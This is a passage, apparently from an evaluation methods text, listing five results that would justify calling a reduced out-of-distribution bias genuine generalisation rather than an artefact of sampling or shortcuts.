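The smallest set of results that would justify calling a negative drift generalisation is therefore fairly demanding:

1. The ID bias is positive on a fresh sample that played no part in choosing the problems. The OOD bias is closer to zero, and the interval on the change in size excludes zero.
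2. Regret is lower on the OOD set and sensitivity is no lower, with the two sets matched for difficulty and the original model showing no similar improvement.
3. The bias stays small when the best decision moves in either direction, with room for errors both ways, and in each group that the tester specified in advance.
4. Rewriting the ID problems in unfamiliar wording reduces their bias too, and several unfamiliar wordings lead to the same decisions.
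5. These results hold for at least two different kinds of shift, including one on which the suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer.
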